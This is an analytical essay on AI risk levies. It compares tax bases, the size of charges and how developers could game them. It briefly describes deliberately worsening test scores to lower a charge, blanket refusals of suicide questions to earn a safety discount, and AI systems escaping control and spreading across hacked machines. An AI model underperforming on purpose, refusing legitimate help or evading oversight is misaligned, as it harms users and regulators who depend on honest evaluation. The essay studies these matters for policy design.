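The uneven response among banks may be the more serious warning, because a few AI systems could create most of the danger. Suppose nine developers each create $1 million of expected harm and a tenth creates $90 million. If a levy leads the first nine to halve their expected harm but has no effect on the tenth, the total falls by less than 5%.

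## What should the charge be measured on?

The levies on bank borrowing measured only part of the risk. An AI levy could have the same flaw, so the choice of tax base matters as much as the rate. A good base rises and falls with the danger, is easy to measure, and is hard to avoid except by making the system safer. It must also suit the timing of the charge. Training compute hardly changes after release, so it can be used for a charge at release but gives the developer no reason to reduce the risk later. A recurring charge needs a base that the developer can still reduce after release.

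| Tax base | How closely it tracks danger | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could avoid it | Timing it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Fairly easy in large data centres | Better algorithms | Training or release |
| Chips | Very loosely | Easy at the point of sale | Chips in another country | Once at sale, or every year |
| Training data | Loosely | Hard without the developer's records | Less data of higher quality | Training or release |
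| Tokens | Follows the amount of use, not the danger of each use | Easy for billed use, hard for in-house use | Running models in-house | Recurring |
| Revenue | Loosely, and misses free models | Easy | Giving the model away to sell something else | Recurring |
| Capability scores | Fairly closely, but ignores safeguards | Moderately hard | Doing badly on the test | Release and major updates |
| Assessed risk | Most closely | Hardest | Influencing the assessor | Either |

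### Compute and chips

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. He thought that the biggest danger came from scale, and that a government could find a few huge training runs more easily than the many individual uses of AI.

Compute has since become a weaker sign of danger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at the same number. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and says that relying on this threshold alone meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.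 Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

A tax on chips could apply once, when a company makes or sells them, or every year. Mowshowitz points out that the tax would also create a record of who owns them. But chips of equal raw speed can differ in how well they run AI models. The research group Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A tax proportional to raw computing capacity would therefore have fallen by more than 40% per unit of potential agent work.

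A tax on data-centre chips would miss open models that can run on a consumer graphics card. The best of these trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Extending the tax to every graphics card would make it fall mostly on people who play video games.

### A tax on training data

Sammet and Wale designed a data tax in 2023 for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. They rejected a flat fee per byte because it would penalise harmless research, such as counting the commonest words on the internet or studying medical images. Their tax also depends on the model's number of parameters, or weights. In its simplest form, without exemptions, it is

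tax = k × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of bytes of new training data and k is a rate that varies with the type of data. Sammet and Wale take ChatGPT to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. To charge $1 billion for it, the government would set k at about $1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that rate, a model with a million parameters and a gigabyte of data would owe 13 cents.

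Splitting the data between several training runs doesn't reduce the tax, because the taxes on the parts add up to the same total. Sammet and Wale considered a formula under which the tax rises more steeply with size, leaving small models almost untaxed. But if someone then found a way to build an equally dangerous model at half the size, the tax on it might be close to zero under the steeper formula, compared with half the original amount under the simple one.

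This data tax is close to a compute tax. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so multiplying parameters by data gives a rough measure of compute. The data tax also has the same weakness as a compute tax, since a developer that threw away the worst nine-tenths of its text and trained an equally capable model on the rest would cut its bill from $1 billion to $100 million.

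One reader of the proposal objected that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more danger than a company that later matches it. If so, a model's marginal harm depends on what is already available, and a tax on absolute size will overcharge followers or undercharge the leader. The reader suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the largest model's size.

### How a fixed rate loses force

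In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a government charges for training in proportion to compute, at $13 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for the same capability fell as fast as that cost, a developer could build an equally capable model a year later and pay $1 million, or two years later and pay about $77,000. Unless defences had improved, the model would be just as dangerous. A developer that used the full 10²⁶ operations for a new model would still pay $13 million, however much more the model could do.

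The real decline could be slower or faster. Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper, while a compute tax depends on the number of operations. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a yearly fall of 3.23-fold on AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold on MATH 500, both mathematics tests. At those rates, the $13 million charge would shrink to about $4 million or $530,000 in a year.

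The government could raise the rate every year to make up for this, but it would need a measure of capability to know by how much. With that measure, it might as well base the charge on capability and use compute only to decide which models to test. The threshold would also need regular cuts, since Anthropic's proposed tenfold reduction would offset only about 11 months of a 13-fold yearly decline.

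### Counting tokens

A tax on use has to define a unit of use. Brian Slesinsky proposed taxing each API call, or request that a program sends to a model, so that people would be less inclined to leave AI running in a loop. Mowshowitz objected that developers would pack more work into each call and train more powerful models to make each one worth the tax. At one cent a call, 100 small requests would cost $1 in tax, while one enormous request would cost one cent. A tax on tokens largely avoids this problem because longer requests use more tokens.

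Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) give the most detailed plan for such a tax in *Position*, a paper on AI's economic risks. They would add a percentage to the price of tokens at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a company that charges $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a country without AI companies or data centres would still receive money. Companies with low revenue would be exempt, as would sales to other businesses.

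Developers could cheat by under-reporting tokens. The same text can divide into tokens in several ways, and a model may produce hidden reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A developer could also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs. This is a black-box audit, because nobody has to look inside the model.
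2. If that fails, the developer pays a norm rate based on average use, an idea borrowed from oil taxation in countries such as Norway. If a model normally uses 2,000 tokens per request, a developer that handles a million requests but reports only 500 million tokens would owe tax on two billion.
3. If the norm rate also fails, outside auditors examine how the model generates its output. This is a white-box audit, which developers are likely to resist because it could expose trade secrets.

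Only white-box audits would work today, because the other two stages require solving open technical problems. The plan also works less well when one company both develops the model and owns the data centre. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, but it would be checking its own tax return. Companies that run open models on their own machines escape the audit. To find them, governments might need a register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

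Even a perfect token count would not show what the tokens were used for. National Law Review adds that less efficient models can use far more tokens for the same task, so a token-based charge could be higher for an inefficient model than for a capable and dangerous one.

### Objections to the token tax

Irwin and colleagues consider whether a tax on FLOP (the number of operations) would be better than a token tax. They accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, but argue that a token tax is more stable. If a developer halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, its FLOP tax on them halves while its token tax stays the same. This is true if the token tax is a fixed sum per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, which would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers.

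Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and cause $1 of expected harm, so a 10% tax equals the harm. If the price falls 13-fold, the tax drops to about 8 cents, but the expected harm is still $1. A government that wants to deter harm should therefore charge a fixed sum per token and revise it when the danger changes.

Other critics say that the tax would discourage innovation or drive companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues suggest starting it only once AI profits reach transformative levels. They give a similar answer to people who cite Jevons' paradox to argue that cheaper AI will spread widely and benefit everyone, much as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Waiting for profits may make sense for a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but a levy on risk that waited would, like a windfall tax, leave risky deployment uncharged until the profits arrived.

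Irwin and colleagues also expect opposition from the United States, which threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and they propose that a group of countries act together. They concede that the audits would be expensive, but think the cost would be small compared with the tax revenue that governments could lose to automation. That argument could not justify the cost of audits for a levy on danger, because such a levy may raise little money if it deters risky deployment.

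### Why revenue experts prefer tokens to compute

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also favour token taxes over compute taxes, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They classify a compute tax as a tax on capital, which would discourage investment in data centres. A token tax on consumers works like a sales tax and does not discourage investment. They would exempt businesses because taxing business inputs distorts production.

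Compute taxes would become more useful later, once autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves. In a simple model of that stage, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best yearly tax on the capital these systems own equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Their calculation does not account for how dangerous the systems are.

According to a footnote, the paper is about raising revenue and does not analyse taxes on social harms or existential risks, so its case against compute taxes doesn't rule out using one as a deterrent. Its exemption for businesses also doesn't suit a levy on risk, because if an AI agent exposes 10,000 people's medical files, the harm is the same whether a hospital or a patient bought the tokens.

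Taxes on revenue have a similar problem. A developer that makes a model safer without changing its price pays the same tax, and one that gives away a dangerous model pays nothing. Still, revenue taxes are easy to collect, and they might work tolerably well for everyday errors that increase with sales.

### Trading permits for computation

A government could also limit computation directly. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving companies free yearly allowances for the computing power they use to run models for consumers. The scheme does not cover training. A company that needs less than its allowance could sell the rest or save it for later. The scheme is meant to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete.

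In their model, a company gets diminishing returns from computation and uses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),

where a is the cost of each operation, b is the price of an allowance for it, and k describes how quickly the returns diminish. If k is 1 and the allowance price is three times the cost of the operation, the company uses half as much computation as it would without the scheme. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the company's profit, but every operation still uses up an allowance that the company could have sold, so the price works like a tax of b.

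Bornstein and Bedi's proposed rules are looser than a true cap on computation. They would base each company's allowances partly on how much computation it already uses, so a company that grew would receive more. The allowances also cover power use rather than the number of operations. If better chips halved the power needed for each operation, a company could run twice as many copies of a dangerous model with the same allowances. Covering power is reasonable for limiting emissions, but a scheme meant to limit danger would have to issue permits for expected harm.

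### How a developer could game a capability score

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He links losses below 0.8 to the recent large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics.

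A levy could use the same score, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) why it would be a poor basis for a limit. He notes that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The table uses Kaplan's figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and adds an invented charge of $1 million for every 0.001 the loss falls below 0.95.

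| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | $46m |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | $46m |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | $48m |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | $74m |

GPT-4.5 would owe the most, although o3 is more capable.

Developers could also make the score worse on purpose. Kaplan warns that changes to training can raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains that letter, and a developer trains its model to give each of those tokens a one-in-a-billion chance. The average loss would rise by about 0.02, saving the developer $20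 million under the charge in the table, and the developer could teach the model the letter later.

Third, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A levy on pretraining could therefore reduce one danger and increase another, much as the bank levies did.

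Pachocki acknowledges several of these limits, according to Mint's *Explained*, including that developers use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, small improvements would bring larger leaps in ability, so a fixed charge per 0.001 improvement would become smaller and smaller relative to the gains in ability.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, hit a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a once-popular knowledge test, scores rose only from 86.4% for GPT-4 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Scores can hardly go above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A levy based on MMLU would barely have changed while models improved greatly.

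Kaplan would combine perplexity, tests of the finished model (including how well it can evade monitoring), and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination is harder to game than a single measure. A regulator should also test the version that customers use, because a developer that hides an ability from the tax office would then have to hide it from buyers too.

### Assessed risk, multiplied by use

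Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if only one has filters that block requests for help with an attack. A risk assessment can account for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes tests in which novices attempt simulated steps towards a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. If 5% succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. Testers could repeat the exercise with the filters on to see how much protection they give. If a model's weights are published, the result without filters matters more, because people who run their own copies can remove the filters.

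Such tests are slow and expensive, and each covers only one kind of threat. A regulator could not repeat them for every user or every day. For running risk, it could instead combine an assessment with a token count:

monthly charge = assessed harm per million tokens × millions of tokens used.

Suppose a developer's model handles 20 trillion tokens a month, and assessors estimate the expected harm at 50 cents per million tokens. The developer owes $10 million for that month. If better filters cut the expected harm to 5 cents per million, it owes $1 million. The charge therefore rises with use and falls when the developer makes the model safer. The charge for the risk of releasing a model doesn't require a token count, because it is based directly on the assessed harm of the release. The developer of an unassessed model could pay a high default rate, which would give it a reason to submit the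 model for testing.

### Systems that no longer answer to anyone

All of these bases assume that somebody receives a bill and can act on it. Mowshowitz objects that a tax cannot stop an AI system that has already escaped human control. A system running on computers it has broken into won't pay for its tokens. A cloud company might cut off an account that runs out of money, but tax authorities work too slowly to catch a system that spreads in hours. He raises the same doubt about models people run on their own machines.

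This objection is right about what happens after an escape, but it is weaker against a charge that applies earlier. Although a charge on poorly contained training runs, like the one in the earlier example, cannot end an escape, it can make one less likely.

A levy is most useful against dangers that a company can reduce in advance and whose damage it can afford to cover, such as customers' misuse of a hosted model, costly mistakes by AI agents, weak protection against theft of the weights, and careless training or release. It does little about a system that has already escaped control or a criminal who runs a stolen copy. Those cases require containment, policing and the power to shut machines down.

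## How large would the charge have to be?

A government that charges for assessed risk has to turn an estimate of danger into a sum of money. The rule is

charge = p × H − L,

where p is the probability that the system causes a harm, H is the cost of that harm to outsiders, and L is what the developer already expects to pay for it, mainly in damages.

### From $5 million to $330 billion

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. A 1% chance of $1 billion of harm, perhaps from an attack on a hospital network, gives an expected harm of $10 million. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm gives an expected harm of $1 billion.

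The third case is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a system kills 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, sparing one person a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000, and sparing 330 million people that chance is worth $330 billion.

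| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | What the developer already expects to pay | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1bn | $10m | $5m, if half of such harms lead to payment | $5m |
| 0.1% | $1tn | $1bn | $100m, if the firm is worth $100bn | $900m |
| 0.01% | $3,300tn | $330bn | At most $10m, for the same firm | About $330bn |

One system can pose all three dangers, in which case the charges add up to about $331 billion. The third danger accounts for 99.7% of that total, so almost all of the charge depends on the probability that is hardest to estimate.

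The charge also depends on the value placed on the victims. Jones tries values of life from $5 million to $15 million, which would put the third charge between $165 billion and $495 billion. He also tries counting one future generation as large as the present one, which with his values triples the charge to $990 billion. Applying the American value of life to all eight billion people alive would give $8 trillion. Lowering the probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million would have a larger proportional effect than any of these changes, cutting the charge a hundredfold to $3.3 billion.

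### When the tax becomes a ban

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At this rate, its revenue would equal the first charge in 40 minutes, the second in five days and the third in almost five years.

Profit is a better test, and even the second charge is heavy when measured against it. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and a $900 million charge would have taken 92% of it. In the third quarter the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). For a developer just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold, the same charge would equal almost two years' revenue.

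Leaving damages aside, the charge works as a ban once p exceeds the expected profit divided by H. The table assumes that a release would earn $5 billion before the charge.

| Size of harm | Chance at which the charge takes the whole profit |
|---|---|
| $1bn | None, because the charge can't exceed $1bn |
| $1tn | 0.5% |
| $3,300tn | About 1 in 660,000 |

Expected profits could be much larger than today's. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing, which makes sense only if the company expects to earn far more than it does now. A developer that expected $400 billion from one model could pay the third charge and go ahead.

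Such a ban may also be a mistake. American output is about $31 trillion a year, so a model that raised it by 1.1% for one year would be worth roughly $340 billion, slightly more than the expected harm in the third case. If the developer received only $50 billion of that benefit, a $330 billion charge would stop the release, even though society should accept it by a narrow margin. For harms of this size, permitting or refusing the release directly is more honest than setting a tax that nobody can pay, and it lets the government count benefits that the developer doesn't receive.

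### How much society should spend on safety

Jones asks a related question, namely what share of its income a country should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. In his model the danger arrives once, after T years. If the country spends a share s of its output on safety in each of those years, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one full year's output would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, with φ and ξ both equal to one half. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

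That is a very large sum for a third of a percentage point, but it follows from the value people place on their lives. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

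The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share of output to spend falls to 5.9%. Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. Raising the top of the risk range to 10% lifted the average to 20.7%.

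In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend on safety was at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That this is close to the $330 billion charge in the third case is a coincidence, because the best level of spending depends on how much safety the next dollar buys, while the right tax depends on how much harm the release would do.

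Jones's model shows that the best amount to spend on reducing a risk can be far below the right charge for imposing it. If the risk is 0.1% and his other baseline values hold, the best amount to spend is zero, because each dollar removes too little danger. Yet a release with a 0.1% chance of killing 330 million people would call for a charge of $3.3 trillion. The developer should still face that charge because it can choose not to release the system, an option Jones's model leaves out.

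The charge can also be larger than the amount society should spend on precautions. In the earlier example, an $80 million precaution halves an expected harm of $1 billion. Society should spend the $80 million, and the charge for the remaining expected harm should be $500 million.

Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. A government that needed $310 billion a year would set the tax rate to raise that amount. The rate might be far above or below the harm that each chip causes.

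A third quantity is the risk that society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In a November slide deck, Jones (2025) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. The least risk-averse people he considers would accept a 33% chance. More risk-averse people would accept 2% or less, since people who are already well off gain little from buying more. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the more risk-averse would accept about 25%.

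### Who could supply the probability?

The largest estimates come from surveys. Jones cites one of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 5% chance of killing 330 million people is an expected harm of $165 trillion, more than five times America's yearly output. The survey estimates cover AI as a whole, but if a single release contributed a thousandth of the 5% risk, the charge would still be $165 billion.

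Individual experts disagree even more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Most people in the field who fear such disasters expect them in a few years, and others doubt that AI progress will run away at all. The evidence is also mixed. The evaluation group METR found that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models.

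Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to giving seemingly precise odds of catastrophe. It accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but argues that analysts should examine the actual paths to disaster. Regulators could apply this to a levy by splitting the probability into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable group tries to use a model for an attack, a 5% chance that the filters fail to stop it, and a 2% chance that the attack then succeeds. The product is one in 10,000. Testers can measure the filters' failure rate fairly well, and the developer can reduce it. The other two probabilities remain guesses, and if all three are too low by a factor of three, the charge is too low by a factor of 27.

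Developers know their own systems best, but they tend to describe the risk in words rather than numbers. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) have headings such as "very unlikely" and "low". The expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster is $50 billion if "very unlikely" means 5%, but $1 billion if it means 0.1%.

Outside reviewers have not closed this gap. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were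 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

In setting a levy, why the danger is low matters as much as whether it is low. If it is low because the models are weak, the developer has not earned a discount for its precautions, and the charge should rise as soon as it builds a stronger model. Jurkovic and colleagues' review was also fairly light, since they relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

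METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Reviewers can apparently judge roughly whether a model has crossed a threshold before they can put a number on the risk.

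### Discounts for precautions

A charge rewards safety if it falls by as much as the expected harm. The $80 million precaution cuts the chance of $1 trillion of harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the developer's total bill should fall by $500 million. For the firm worth $100 billion, $450 million of this saving comes from a lower levy and $50 million from lower expected damages. A safeguard that left the probability unchanged but limited the harm to $500 billion should save the firm just as much.

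A regulator that cannot reassess every system could publish a list of precautions and the percentage that each takes off the charge. Each discount should apply to what is left of the charge after the others. If two independent precautions each halve the danger, a quarter of it remains, and the expected harm falls from $1 billion to $250 million. Adding the two discounts would cancel the charge. If both precautions stop the same attackers, the second should bring little or no further discount.

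Risk tiers need less information because the regulator only has to sort systems into a few bands and set one charge for each. This suits evidence as rough as METR's. The drawback is that the charge jumps at each boundary. Suppose the charge is $1 billion for systems with an expected harm above $800 million, and $500 million for those between $200 million and $800 million. The developer can take the $80 million precaution or a weaker one that costs $20 million. The table excludes damages.

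| Choice | Expected harm | Total cost if the charge equals expected harm | Total cost under tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Weaker precaution ($20m) | $790m | $810m | $520m |
| Stronger precaution ($80m) | $500m | $580m | $580m |

Under tiers, the developer picks the weaker precaution, which saves it $60 million and leaves outsiders with $290 million more in expected harm. Once expected harm is below the tier threshold, the developer gains nothing from further safety work unless it can bring that harm under $200 million. More tiers would make the jumps between them smaller, but the regulator would need finer estimates.

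### Credits and surcharges

Governments can also reward safety through the ordinary income tax. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research, larger deductions for testing and alignment work than for capability work, and a credit for customers who buy AI products certified as reliable. Developers whose systems endanger the public would pay surcharges and repay earlier tax benefits.

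A research credit would make precautions cheaper, but a developer that did no safety work would still owe nothing extra for releasing a dangerous system. With a 25% credit, the $80 million precaution would cost the firm $60 million, which is still more than the $50 million it would save in expected damages. The credit would have to exceed 37.5% before the firm would take the precaution. A useless safety programme that cost $80 million would earn the same credit.

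An unprofitable developer owes no income tax, so a tax credit would not help it unless the government paid the credit in cash. The customer credit avoids this problem and could help a safer product compete with a cheaper one. It would have little effect on criminals, who are unlikely to choose a model because it is certified.

Arbel sees an advantage in using the Internal Revenue Service, which already judges whether companies' research claims are genuine. Safety claims may be harder to judge, because the same training run can make a model both safer and more capable.

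### A tax that follows an index of harms

Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax lawyer, makes the most direct case for using tax to regulate AI. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* argues that most of the American tax code exists to influence behaviour. He prefers taxes to bans partly because the United States abandoned Prohibition in favour of heavy taxes on alcohol.

His plan would score each AI program on several harms, such as how often it invents facts or how much copyrighted text went into it, and tax the program's income at a rate based on those scores. He modeled the scores on the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental and social conduct. Officials could revise the scoring as AI changes, whereas he doubts that the EU's fixed risk categories will stay accurate. Lawsuits are even slower. The copyright case over Google's scanning of library books took ten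 years. He told Transformer, in *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, that tax "can be adjusted on an ongoing basis", perhaps more easily than direct regulation.

The indices would work better for frequent errors than for rare catastrophes, as risk-based insurance does. This income tax, like a windfall tax, would collect nothing from an unprofitable program, however bad its scores.

Avi-Yonah would treat each autonomous program as a legal person, so that the tax falls on the program and not on the rest of its owner's business. To achieve this, the law would make owners fully liable for any program they did not place in a separate company. He expects every developer to create such companies to limit its liability. That would increase the levy needed for the largest harms. If the firm worth $100 billion moved its system into a subsidiary with $1 billion, the levy on a 0.1% chance of a $1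 trillion disaster would have to rise from $900 million to $999 million, almost everything the subsidiary owned.

### When the developer can influence the estimate

If a lower estimate is worth $500 million, a developer will spend a great deal on lobbying to get one. The damage depends on how the lobbying changes the regulator's estimates. Suppose it makes them too low by the same proportion for every version of a system. If the estimates are 80% too low, the $80 million precaution still cuts the charge by $100 million, so the developer takes it, although the developer pays far too little overall. If they are 90% too low, the precaution cuts the charge by only $50 million, and the developer skips it.

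The problem is worse if the developer can earn the discount without taking the precaution. Arbel calls this "safety-washing" and would require detailed safety documents and comparison with industry benchmarks. But Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to game and that results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). If the discount depended on a test that counts refusals, a developer could earn it by making the model refuse every question about suicide, which would make the model worse for users who need help.

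Taking back the discount is not enough to deter cheating. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on a safeguard that exists only for show, and the assessor halves the charge, saving the developer $500 million. If auditors have a 25% chance of finding out, the developer expects to repay only $125 million. Repayment and penalties together would have to total about $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable.

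The assessor's independence matters as much as the penalties. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its access depends on their consent. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. Mother Jones reports that in the later study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. It also reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

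These arrangements may be tolerable for voluntary reviews, but not for reviews that decide a bill of $1 billion. A government would need to choose the assessors itself, bar them for some years from taking jobs with the companies they assess, and give them a legal right to see evidence that stays secret from competitors. A developer that withheld the evidence for a precaution would pay as if it had not taken that precaution.

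## How do rivals, borders and announced start dates change the effect?

A levy that would persuade a lone developer to wait may fail when a rival is close to releasing a similar system. The developer then loses customers as well as time by waiting, and the rival may work in a country that has no such levy.

### Why racing makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing less safety helps a team win, but the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

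If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity would remove the danger from the two-team race entirely, because losing to a safe rival would no longer be so bad.

Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. A levy based on capability scores would produce this kind of information, so a tax office might do better to keep the scores confidential.

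The paper contains no levy, but adding one is simple. Suppose the winner pays τ times its system's chance of disaster. In the two-team case, each team then chooses

s = 1/2 + τ/(1 + τ),

again up to a maximum of 1. If τ is 0.5, safety rises to 0.83 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If only one team has to pay, it chooses 0.78, the other chooses 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 28%. The team that doesn't pay becomes more careful too, because it can now win without cutting as many corners. A charge on one team therefore achieves about two-thirds of what a charge on both would.

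### Two developers and an early release

The result is less encouraging when developers face a yes-or-no choice. Suppose two developers each have a system that needs six more months of safety work, and each can wait or release early. The table shows one developer's profit.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 3 |
| Developer releases early | 14 | 6 |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn 6 each. If both waited, they would earn 10 each. A charge above 4 on early release makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Both then wait, so neither pays the charge and each earns 4 more than it did without the levy. If the charge is between 3 and 4, one developer still releases early, because doing so earns more than waiting as long as the other waits.

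This gives developers a reason to want such a charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's dangers worse. The two developers could instead agree to wait, but competition law might forbid the agreement, and each would gain 4 by breaking it.

Now suppose the charge is 5 and the second developer is abroad and pays nothing. The home developer expects its rival to release early, so it can earn 3 by waiting or 6 − 5 = 1 by releasing. It waits, while the rival releases and earns 14. There is still one early release, which halves the danger if each system would have harmed different people. But if criminals need only one unsafe system and can use the foreign one just as easily, the levy barely reduces the danger.

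A subsidy would be better for the home developer than a tax. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose in *Racing to Safety* tax credits that make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. In the game, paying the home developer 4 to wait would raise its profit from 3 to 7, so it would wait and be better off than without any policy. But the foreign developer would still release early, and taxpayers would have to fund the subsidy.

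### How much one laboratory can achieve alone

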